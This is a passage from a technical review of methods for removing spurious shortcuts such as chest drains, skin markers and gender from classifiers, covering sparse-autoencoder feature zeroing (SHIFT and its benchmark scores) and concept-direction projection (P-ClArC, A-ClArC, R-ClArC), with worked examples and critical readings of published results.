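The result is encouraging, but it depends more on human labels than it first appears. The team needed drain labels both to balance the 600 X-rays by drain and disease and to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A hospital that had never considered drains could not have done either. With so few test patients in each group, a lead of a few points over balanced training means little. Accuracy of 56% in the worst group is barely better than chance, so the repair removed much of the damage from the shortcut but did not produce a good detector.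 It is also unclear whether the monitor leads and image borders made any difference, because the narrow prompt left them out and did just as well.

### Concepts that resist a yes or no

A drain is easy to judge irrelevant once someone has found it. Cues that have a real connection with the disease are harder, and skin markers are the standard example. Pahde and colleagues describe them as having medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome. In the ISIC collection of skin images, which is used to train many melanoma models, pen marks and rulers tend to appear beside malignant lesions and plasters beside benign ones. A dermatologist draws on the skin around a mole that looks worrying, so the ink reflects an expert's opinion. A model that relies on the ink will score well on pictures from that dermatologist's clinic but be of no use to someone whose mole no doctor has examined yet. To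 decide whether the ink is irrelevant, the reviewer therefore has to know where the model will be used, which a heatmap can't show.

Follicle size raises a similar difficulty. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is informative in a way that a watermark is not. Delzer and Bender still count it as a shortcut, because the number of cell layers is what distinguishes the stages. A reviewer who didn't know that definition would probably keep the feature.

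A cue may also be spurious for one class and valid for another. CheXpert has a separate label for medical devices, and a model should use a drain to predict that label. A single keep-or-remove decision for the whole model cannot record this difference. *Salient ImageNet* records it by storing a judgement for each pair of class and feature. The cycle of Pahde and colleagues can take it into account if the annotator ranks images by the concept's relevance to one class instead of by its activation.

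A feature that mixes a real sign with an artefact is the hardest case for a reviewer. Pahde and colleagues mention that a melanoma model may represent the colour patterns of a dangerous lesion together with natural differences in skin tone. Fel and colleagues' scoring scheme in effect keeps such mixtures, because a feature that the language model rates as ambiguous scores about 5, well below the removal cutoff of 8.

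Figures on how often two reviewers agree about a concept's relevance are hard to find. *Salient ImageNet* decided each case by a majority of five votes, so the result doesn't show whether the vote was five to none or three to two. In the CheXpert experiment, the general prompt listed medical devices, which include tubes and drains, as spurious. Yet six of the 24 features that the language model had scored as tubes under the narrow prompt fell below the cutoff for spurious cues under the general one, so the result for a quarter of these clear cases depended on how the team had worded the prompt.

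The closest human measurement concerns whether something is in the image at all. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists judged whether labels from a language model were right for a set of chest X-rays. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

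which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between individual radiologists and the majority vote it was 0.622, and this probably flatters them, since each radiologist's own vote helps to make the majority. For individual findings, agreement ranged from 0.809 for hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, down to 0.484 for airspace opacity, a hazy whitening of the lung. Reviewers who differ this much over whether a haze is present will hardly agree better on whether a feature that responds to haze is legitimate. The radiologists could originally choose between "agree all", "agree mostly" and "disagree", but they did not use the last two consistently, and the team had to merge them into one.

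## Zeroing a concept after training

The quickest way to remove concepts that a reviewer has rejected is to set their activations to zero between the encoder and the head each time the model runs, leaving both parts unchanged. The edit needs no new labels, and a hospital can reverse it at any time. The drawback is that training fitted the head's other weights and its cutoff while those concepts were still present.

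### Zero or the average

Take again the invented pneumothorax head that uses the drain and the visible lung edge, or pleural line. Each activation is now either 0 or 1, and half of the training patients have a drain. A score, or logit, above zero still counts as a positive finding:

logit = 2 × (pleural line) + 3 × (chest drain) − 2.5

| Patient | Unedited | Drain set to 0 | Drain set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
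| Sick, with drain | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sick, no drain | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Healthy, with drain | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Healthy, no drain | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

As in the first example, the model misses every sick patient after zeroing, because they all score −0.5. Mean replacement instead sets the activation to its training average of 0.5. Every sick patient then scores +1 and every healthy patient scores −1, so all four predictions are right.

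If the drain's activation is h, its average activation is h̄ and its weight is w, zeroing subtracts wh from the logit, while mean replacement subtracts wh and adds wh̄. The resulting logits differ by wh̄, which is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for every patient. Both edits therefore rank the patients identically and give the same AUC, differing only in where the cutoff falls in that ranking.

The offset of −2.5 was right for a head in which the drain added 1.5 on average. Zeroing removes that 1.5 without replacing it, so all patients move towards "healthy". The head had learned to treat a missing drain as evidence against disease, and zeroing marks the drain as missing for every patient.

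Mean replacement restores the average logit but doesn't guarantee a good cutoff. If a share p of the training patients have a drain, sick patients score 3p − 0.5 after the edit and healthy ones score 3p − 2.5. The predictions are right only when p lies between one sixth and five sixths. On data from a surgical ward where nine patients in ten have a drain, healthy patients would score 0.2, so the model would flag everyone. Refitting the offset after the edit is safer. Even training data in which drain and disease always coincide is enough for refitting, provided that no other concept in the head encodes the drain.

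If the head has several layers, the choice between zero and the average affects more than the offset. Zero usually means that a feature is inactive, an input the head often received in training. The average for a feature such as a drain falls between present and absent, which is not true of any patient. A nonlinear head may respond to this in-between value in untested ways.

### Pruning image classifiers

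Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou made an early test of this kind of pruning on image classifiers in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They turned trained networks into concept models by measuring how far the networks' activations lay along a set of concept directions and fitting a sparse linear head to the results. They trained some models on photographs in which an object always appeared with the same companion, such as a bed with a dog, and asked users to pick concepts to delete. Deleting these concepts raised accuracy on photographs without the pairing, with no retraining and no data from the new setting. Accuracy rose further when they also scaled up the edited class's remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, which addresses the same kind of imbalance as in the drain example.

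Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medicine in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. They trained the prototype model on images of fractures and skin cancer, found prototypes for cues such as text on an X-ray, and showed that a person could correct the model by disabling unwanted prototypes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) split the activations behind each ImageNet class into components, and people labelled the spurious ones. The model often predicted a class from images that showed only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Their correction subtracts a spurious component's contribution to the class score only when that contribution is positive.

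### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

In these models the concepts feed directly into the head. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, usually sits in the middle of a larger network, whose later layers take ordinary activations as input, not a list of features. The decoder must therefore turn the edited features back into an activation vector before the next layer runs.

The decoder's output x̂ never matches the original activations x exactly, so someone has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that it held between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations in a small language model. When they left it out of the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, the model's performance suffered severely. The usual practice is therefore to add the error back:

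x′ = x̂ − (sum of hᵢfᵢ over the rejected features) + e = x − (sum of hᵢfᵢ over the rejected features)

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the intervention then changes only the targeted features. But if a linear head with weights w reads the edited activations, the error e still contributes the same term, w·e, to its output. If e differs systematically between patients with and without a drain, the head can still respond to the drain, even after the reviewer has zeroed every drain feature in the dictionary. A small error is only limited reassurance, because a cue that is simply present or absent can be encoded with very little variance.

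### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used this edit in SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training set all professors were men and all nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

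The team used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, as the encoder and kept it fixed. They averaged its activations over all the words of each biography and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. They had also trained autoencoders on the word embeddings, which the model looks up for each piece of a word before any further processing, and on several kinds of activation in every later layer.

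A person cannot review all the features of so many dictionaries, so Marks and colleagues first estimated how much each one mattered. If m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the effect of a feature on one biography is

effect = m(with the feature set to 0) − m(unedited)

Computing the effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so the team estimated it from the gradient of m (its rate of change), measured at ten steps between the feature's actual value and zero. The 67 features with large effects formed a "circuit".

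The team then inspected each of the 67 features by looking at the passages in a large general text collection on which it fired most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One feature fired on female-related words in biographies of women and raised the probability of "husband" and "née", so they rejected it. Another fired on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero. They never used labels that separate gender from profession.

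The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how the same predictions score as guesses of the person's gender, so 50% means the predictions no longer follow gender.

| Edit to the Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random features zeroed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
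| 55 features, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT: 55 features, chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then head retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| No edit, but trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equally large, accuracy on the groups that fit the training pattern and on those that break it can be calculated from the first two columns. For male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern, accuracy is profession + gender − 50. For the other two groups, it is profession − gender + 50. SHIFT raised accuracy on the pattern-breaking groups from 24.5% to 84.5% but lowered it on the pattern-fitting groups from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining the head brought the two figures to 91.1% and 95.1%. Either way, a clinic whose patients all resembled the training data would see only a drop in accuracy.

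Switching off random features changed nothing, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the model. This is a weak test, though, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text. For a harder test, the team used the balanced data to find the neurons that contributed most to gender predictions, and set them to their average values. These neurons also contributed to profession predictions, so removing them helped much less. Removing the features the reviewers chose gave the same average accuracy as removing features chosen using gender labels, and accuracy in the worst group was 13 points higher.

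In a later version of the paper, Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a much larger language model, and zeroed 43 of the 46 features in its circuit. The predictions stopped following gender, and the gender score fell from 81.9% to 51.5%. But profession accuracy reached only 76.0%, and worst-group accuracy only 50.0%. Accuracy on the groups that fit the pattern fell from about 100% to about 78%. Retraining the linear head on the same biased biographies then raised profession accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%.

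Retraining a head cannot put information back into the activations, so the edited activations must still have contained good evidence of profession. Most of the damage came from the head's weights and offset, which suited the unedited activations, as in the drain example. Retraining on biased data was safe here because too little of the gender signal was left for the head to relearn it. Enouen and Galhotra's method for concept bottleneck models also retrains after removal.

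### Deleting the words instead

Short biographies reveal gender largely through a few words, such as "she" and "Mr". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the task too easy to validate the method. The post repeats the Pythia experiment but zeroes only the ten rejected features at the word embeddings. This gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from zeroing all 55 rejected features. Zeroing only the other 45 gave about 84% and 58.5%, so most of the improvement came from changing the word embeddings, before the language model had processed the text.

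Without using the autoencoder, the authors then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts and fitted a classifier to the model's first layer. It scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. The comparison slightly favours the word filter, which reached only 86.5% overall at the layer that Marks and colleagues used. The authors object to the dataset and do not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They call for tests on concepts that a word filter cannot catch.

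The objection matters for medical images. A technician could crop out or paint over a surgeon's ink or a burned-in letter, a little like deleting a pronoun from a biography. A stain that tints the whole tissue can't be removed so easily, and an experiment with biographies is weak evidence that zeroing features would remove its influence on the model.

### Incomplete dictionaries

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) came close to directly testing whether a concept can survive through the reconstruction error. They applied SHIFT to the same Pythia classifier but cut each autoencoder from 32,768 features to 4,096, to imitate a dictionary that lacks some of the relevant features. SHIFT could then no longer switch off whatever the missing features represented.

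Zeroing with the small dictionary left the gender score at 68.2%, compared with 54.0% for the full one, and worst-group accuracy at 48.6%, compared with 76.0%. Retraining the head hardly helped, giving a gender score of 68.8% and worst-group accuracy of 57.1%. This would be expected if the activations still contained gender, because a head retrained on biased data will use any gender information the edit leaves behind.

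A small dictionary trained on the right kind of text can outperform one eight times its size. Muhamed and colleagues also trained the small autoencoders further on 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, retrieved for its similarity to five of the biographies. With these specialised dictionaries, zeroing alone brought the gender score to 52.2% and worst-group accuracy to 78.8%, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5%. This is a reason for a hospital to train its autoencoder on images like its own.

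Specialising the full-size dictionaries raised worst-group accuracy after zeroing from 76.0% to 88.5%, but this comparison is less well controlled. The 76.0% is identical to the result Marks and colleagues got with features chosen by a person. For the specialised dictionaries, Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to help choose the features and tuned how many to remove. Part of the gain may come from the labels and tuning. After retraining, the difference was only half a percentage point.

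### Results on larger language models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares SHIFT with CircuitLasso, a method that uses less computation to find the features to review. CircuitLasso fits a linear model that predicts profession from the features of a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then reviews the features with the largest weights and zeroes those related to gender. The table shows accuracy on the balanced biographies for two sizes of Gemma-2. The keyword method, a comparison from the original study, scores each biography by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure" and predicts profession from those scores alone.

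| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Twenty keywords | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Balanced training data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

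All the edits brought the gender score to within three points of 50%, so zeroing alone was enough to stop the predictions from following gender. A good classifier also required retraining the head, which added between 15 and 22 points of profession accuracy in both models. The difference in accuracy between the two ways of choosing features was much smaller. CircuitLasso's advantage is mainly speed. On the 9B model it took 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908, not counting the time a person needs to read the features.

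The keyword method did about as well as retrained SHIFT on the larger model, and it needed no autoencoder or review of features. It uses a list of concepts to keep, which leaves out gender. This method is easier when experts can name everything that should count, as they perhaps can for professors and nurses. Removing concepts is more useful when the legitimate evidence is too varied to list in full, which is common in medical images.

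Zeroing can also change a language model's own output, without a separate classifier. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) zeroed selected features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce its demographic stereotypes. Zeroing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, however, features chosen by correlation worked better, so no single rule for choosing features suited every case.

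### The spurious correlation removal score

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of features, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal. It measures accuracy on balanced data three times and computes

score = (ablated − base) / (oracle − base)

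The base is the accuracy of the classifier trained on biased data, "ablated" is its accuracy after zeroing, and the oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 means that zeroing recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means that it recovered none. The score is negative if zeroing lowers accuracy. For the original Pythia experiment, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

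An automatic method for choosing features multiplies the classifier's weight on a feature's direction by the difference in the feature's average activation between the two classes. The product is the feature's contribution to the gap between the classes' average scores. In one version, a language model then discards features that look relevant to the task. The other version instead ranks features by their effect on a second classifier, trained to predict the spurious label. The scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, and the version without the language model takes only seconds.

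The quick version requires labels for the shortcut, so it measures how well a dictionary isolates an already identified concept, not whether a reviewer would have found it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* notes that the classifier is not retrained after the edit. A misplaced offset, like the one that made the zeroed drain head miss every sick patient, therefore also lowers the score, although a short refit might have corrected it.

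Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the test part of a standard suite in *SAEBench*, applying it and seven other measures to more than 200 autoencoders. They argue that zeroing is a stricter test than steering, which sets features to chosen values. Steering a few features strongly can change a model's behaviour even if many others carry the same concept, but zeroing removes the concept's influence only if every feature that carries it is zeroed.

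"Feature absorption" is one reason that lists of features are incomplete. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. A reviewer who switches off the "mammal" feature then leaves the "pig" feature on. Similarly, a feature that seems to detect drains in general might not activate for a common type of drain that has its own feature. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from nested parts of the dictionary as well as from the whole, scored best on both removal and absorption.

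Later scores have often been low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested combinations of eight autoencoders on four pairs of professions, using one layer of Pythia-70M and zeroing 20 features. The best method, boosting, trains each new autoencoder on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. It scored 0.066 for professors and nurses and between 0.013 and 0.045 for the other pairs, while a single large autoencoder scored between 0.006 and 0.047. Pooling eight autoencoders with different random starts did worst. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the pool contained more than 20 near-copies of the gender features, so that some stayed active after the zeroing.

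These scores are far below the 0.86 of the original experiment with the same language model. That experiment edited several layers at once and removed 55 features, including ten at the word embeddings, where gender is easiest to remove. The lower scores come from editing a single layer with a short list of features, so they do not contradict the original result. They do suggest that it depended on a broad intervention and might not carry over to other settings.

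*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on the measure. Chanin evaluated one widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.174 with ten features zeroed and 0.351 with 500. For a difference between two single evaluations to be meaningful, it would have to be at least 0.031 with ten features and 0.086 with 500. The advantage of boosting over a single large autoencoder was between 0.007 and 0.019. Gadgil and colleagues averaged five runs on a different model, so these thresholds do not carry over exactly, but margins this small call for caution.

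A good measure should also improve as an autoencoder trains. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that their score did so on average. When Chanin followed four autoencoders through training, the score with 500 features zeroed fell, and the score with ten features zeroed fell for two of the four. On artificial data, where the true features are known, scores with many features zeroed were negatively correlated with the quality of the dictionary. Chanin advises against using the score to compare autoencoders at all. The edited classifier's accuracy in each group, measured on the user's own data, is a more direct guide for choosing a dictionary to remove a shortcut.

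## Projecting a concept direction out of a trained network

When an artefact, such as a slight change in brightness, has no unit of its own to zero, one can project out a concept direction instead. Projecting out the wrong direction leaves part of the artefact in place and removes something else.

### Fitting the direction

The traditional method is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it. The classifier's weights, one per neuron, then serve as the direction. A simpler method is to average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a pattern-based vector, which reverses the classifier's task. Write a for the activations of an image and t for its label, 1 with the artefact and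 0 without. The classifier predicts the label from the activations, while the pattern p predicts the activations from the label:

classifier: t ≈ w·a + b

pattern: a ≈ tp + c

Least squares gives the pattern p = cov(a, t) / var(t) for each neuron. With yes-or-no labels, this pattern is exactly the difference of means between the two classes. The regression form is still useful for adding constraints, such as requiring most entries of p to be zero.

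The classifier's direction can be very different from the difference of means. Suppose a drain adds 1 to the first of two neurons, and the X-ray's exposure, which varies widely and is unrelated to drains, adds the same amount e to both. The activations are then (d + e, e), where d is 1 with a drain and 0 without. Exposure averages out between images with and without drains, so the difference of means is (1, 0), the true effect of a drain. But subtracting the second neuron from the first is the best way to detect a drain, because it cancels the exposure and leaves exactly d. A classifier will therefore learn weights proportional to (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the true effect.

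The direction (1, −1) detects the drain perfectly, but it is the wrong one to remove. Projecting it out turns the activations into (e + d/2, e + d/2), which halves the drain's effect on the first neuron and adds the other half to the second, which the drain didn't affect before. Projecting out (1, 0) gives (0, e), which doesn't depend on the drain at all.

Pahde and colleagues call anything like the exposure a distractor. They also show that classifiers are sensitive to scale. If one neuron's values are a thousand times larger than the others', so is the artefact's effect on that neuron, but the classifier can use that effect with only a thousandth of the weight. Rescaling the neurons first helps, though in their tests the pattern was the more accurate direction either way.

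### How close the directions come to the true change

Measuring the accuracy of a fitted direction requires pairs of images that differ only in the artefact. Subtracting one image's activations from the other's gives the true change. The cosine between this change and the fitted direction is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are at right angles. The 2022 study made such pairs for timestamps on skin images, brightened X-rays of hands, and parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true change than the SVM direction was, but the SVM separated the two sets better.

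In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a ResNet18 with two artefacts. One was a green box next to birds from FunnyBirds, a dataset of rendered birds with interchangeable parts. The other was a bright reflection on skin images from ISIC2019. They fitted each direction once to generated pairs and once to ordinary images from the dataset.

| Artefact | Images used for fitting | Cosine, pattern | Cosine, classifier |
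|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box | Ordinary images | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection | Generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection | Ordinary images | 0.469 | 0.328 |

In the same network, SVMs detected the green box with 94.1% accuracy and the reflection with 98.4%. The box classifier reached this accuracy even though its weight vector was almost at right angles to the change the box causes in the activations.

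If the true change has a cosine of c with the direction, projection leaves a remainder √(1 − c²) times as long as the original change. If the average cosines from generated pairs are typical, removing the classifier's direction for the green box would leave 99.5% of the length, and removing the pattern direction would leave 57%. For the reflection, the figures are 94% and 79%. Some of the remainder comes from the box hiding parts of some birds, and the head may ignore some of the remainder. Even so, the pattern direction, the better of the two, seems to miss a good deal of the artefact.

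The pattern can also fail badly. Bareeva and colleagues fitted it for plasters in EfficientNet-B0, and its cosine with the true change was 0.454 when they used generated pairs but −0.077 when they used ordinary images. This is probably because averaging cancels only distractors that are unrelated to the artefact. Plasters in ISIC2019 appear beside benign moles, so the average images with and without a plaster also differ in the lesion. Comparing images within a single diagnosis, as Fel and colleagues did for the drain, reduces this problem.

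Pahde and colleagues (2025) recommend using the SVM to find images with an artefact and the pattern to remove it, because each estimate does its task well.

### Projective Class Artifact Compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) developed projection into a correction method called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. The method sets every image's value along the concept direction to that of an average image without the artefact, rather than to zero.

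Let v be the direction, scaled to length one, and z the mean activation of artefact-free images. The corrected activation h should satisfy v·h = v·z and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original a. Moving at right angles to v does not change v·h, so the shortest move is along v alone, and h = a − kv for some number k. Because v·v = 1, the condition becomes v·a − k = v·z, which gives k = v·(a − z). In matrix notation, the result is

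h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

For a linear head with weights w, this replaces the artefact's contribution to the score, (w·v)(v·a), with the constant (w·v)(v·z). Changing w to w − (w·v)v and adding the constant to the offset therefore builds the correction into the head. In a deeper network, the projection becomes an extra layer. Neither case needs training beyond fitting v.

The choice of z affects the cutoff, much as the choice between zero and the average does for a single unit. Anders and colleagues used artefact-free images for z so that clean images would keep their scores. In their two-class illustration, this left the decision boundary closer to the class that had contained the artefact. They suggest averaging over all images of that class to move the boundary back towards the middle.

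Removing several artefacts requires a joint projection. If the columns of V are the directions and z is the mean of images free of all the artefacts concerned, Bareeva and colleagues derive

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between directions. Without it, removing one direction can bring back another. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0, 1) has no component along v₁. Projecting out v₂ alone, with z at zero, gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along v₁.

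Anders and colleagues tried P-ClArC on a VGG-16 that had learned to associate colourful plasters with benign moles. They added the plaster direction to the activations of every image, which at layer 4 reduced the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30. With the projection in place, it was 0.96. The formula guarantees most of this recovery, because adding any multiple of v to a leaves h(a) unchanged. The 0.96 shows only that projection did little harm to the unaltered images, most of which the model had seen in training. More relevant evidence comes from heatmaps for three example images, in which projection at layer 10 reduced the influence of the plasters and increased that of the moles.

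A test on photos of faces was less successful. The model had learned that shirt collars indicate men, and the dataset had so few women with collars that the team fitted the direction on men alone. The projection also suppressed uncovered ears, treated a pearl necklace as a collar, and did not reliably reduce the influence of collars in photos of women. It introduced more errors than it corrected, so accuracy fell. A drain direction fitted only on patients with pneumothorax could similarly fail on patients without it.

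### Fine-tuning on added artefacts

Projection doesn't retrain the later layers, so Anders and colleagues describe it as suppressing an artefact, not unlearning it. Their alternative, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), adds the artefact to images of every class and continues training. The formula is the same, except that z is now the mean activation of images with the artefact. During fine-tuning, they applied this shift to each image with probability one half and froze the layers below it so that the direction still represented the artefact. The artefact then no longer indicates one class, so training encourages the later layers to rely on other evidence.

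Fine-tuning in this way left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged for four ImageNet artefacts, including a mannequin's head in pictures of stoles. It gave much higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning when the team added the artefact direction to all test images, but this shows only that the model had learned to ignore the fitted direction. For a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, heatmaps showed that the pattern still had some influence, so the direction had probably not captured it.

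Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods in their 2023 study. As an artefact, they wrote "Clever Hans" on some of the training images of one class of skin lesion and on every test image. The table shows accuracy on these test images.

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.6% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2% | 29.8% | 79.4% |

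Projection did not help here. The directions came from linear classifiers, so poor alignment is a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning largely repaired EfficientNet-B0, though the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.8% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning hardly helped VGG-16, perhaps because the team retrained only the last layers, which could not learn another strategy. With real plasters cut from other images and pasted in, neither method changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points.

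After fine-tuning, the inserted text reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy much less, but the share of heatmap relevance on the text barely changed, going from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this is because A-ClArC encourages the model to develop alternatives to the artefact rather than directly penalising its use.

### Entanglement and the cost to clean images

P-ClArC assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to v. If so, all artefact-free images have about the same value along v, and the projection barely changes them. Otherwise, the projection damages images without the artefact.

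With v = (1, 0) again, a useful direction u = (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with v. An image that shows the useful sign at full strength has the activation u, and a head that takes the dot product with u receives u·u = 1. Projection sets v·z to 0, which leaves (0, 0.8), so the same head receives only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In general, a cosine of c reduces the signal from 1 to 1 − c², so the loss is only 4% at a cosine of 0.2 but 81% at 0.9.

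Choosing another z shifts all images by the same amount, so it cannot widen the gap between images with and without the sign. A refitted head could do better by using the direction (0, 1), where the signal is 0.8. But the appeal of P-ClArC is that it requires no refitting, and if the head and cutoff stay the same, the model may miss patients with faint signs.

Overlaps this large occur in practice. Bareeva and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B0 on bird images with ten kinds of background object and found cosines as high as 0.90 between an object's direction and the average direction of a class. In their skin model, artefact-free images scored high on the reflection direction when they showed pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

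Even when a direction is perfectly fitted, projecting it out can remove information that is valid for some classes. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdle may also remove the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse.

### Reactive correction

Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC) applies the projection only when a condition is met. The network first processes the image as usual. If the condition is met, the later layers run again on the projected activations; otherwise, the original prediction stands. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, that an SVM detects the artefact in the activations, or both. A doctor looking at a heatmap could also trigger the correction by hand. The same conditions could be used with other concept-erasure methods,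 such as LEACE and INLP.

In the first FunnyBirds experiment, the team put a green box beside a third of the class 0 training birds and relabelled those birds as class 1. The networks learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. The correct label for test birds with a box was class 0. Each cell gives accuracy on birds without a box, then on birds with one.

| When the projection applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
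|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% / 12.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1% / 100% | 59.9% / 0% | 91.6% / 3.0% |
| Network predicts class 1 | 40.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| SVM detects the box | 97.6% / 97.0% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 3.0% |
| Both | 97.6% / 97.0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |

The reactive versions clearly protect clean birds, but the scores suggest that their apparent removal of ResNet18's dependence on the box is not real. There were 100 test birds of each class, and the percentages imply that 33 of those in class 0 had a box. A model that assigned every bird to class 0 would get all 33 of these right, along with 67 of the 167 clean birds, or 40.1%. ResNet18 with constant projection has exactly these scores. VGG16 has the scores of a model that assigns every bird to class 1, which would get 100 of the 167 clean birds right,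 or 59.9%.

When the SVM detects a box, ResNet18 applies a projection and then apparently predicts class 0 whatever the bird looks like. The 97.0% therefore measures how often the SVM detects the box, not how well the network classifies the bird. The network would presumably misclassify a class 1 bird with a box. Its prediction still depends on the box, but in the opposite direction. In the other two networks, no version of the correction raised accuracy on birds with a box.

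The second experiment used ten classes of bird and ten background objects, which appeared only with class 0. Removing all ten directions from every image reduced accuracy on clean birds from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Projecting only when both conditions held kept accuracy at 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%. The benefit is less clear, as the objects' share of the heatmap relevance fell only slightly, from 5.2% to 3.8% in ResNet18. Accuracy on birds with the objects is uninformative for ResNet18 and VGG16 because these birds all belong to class 0, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on these birds fell from 97.0% to 1.5%, so the projection destroyed the evidence from the birds along with the shortcut.

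For ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues corrected for plasters, skin markers and reflections. They also made an extra test set by adding a reflection to every image. Here each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with an added reflection.

| When the projection applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
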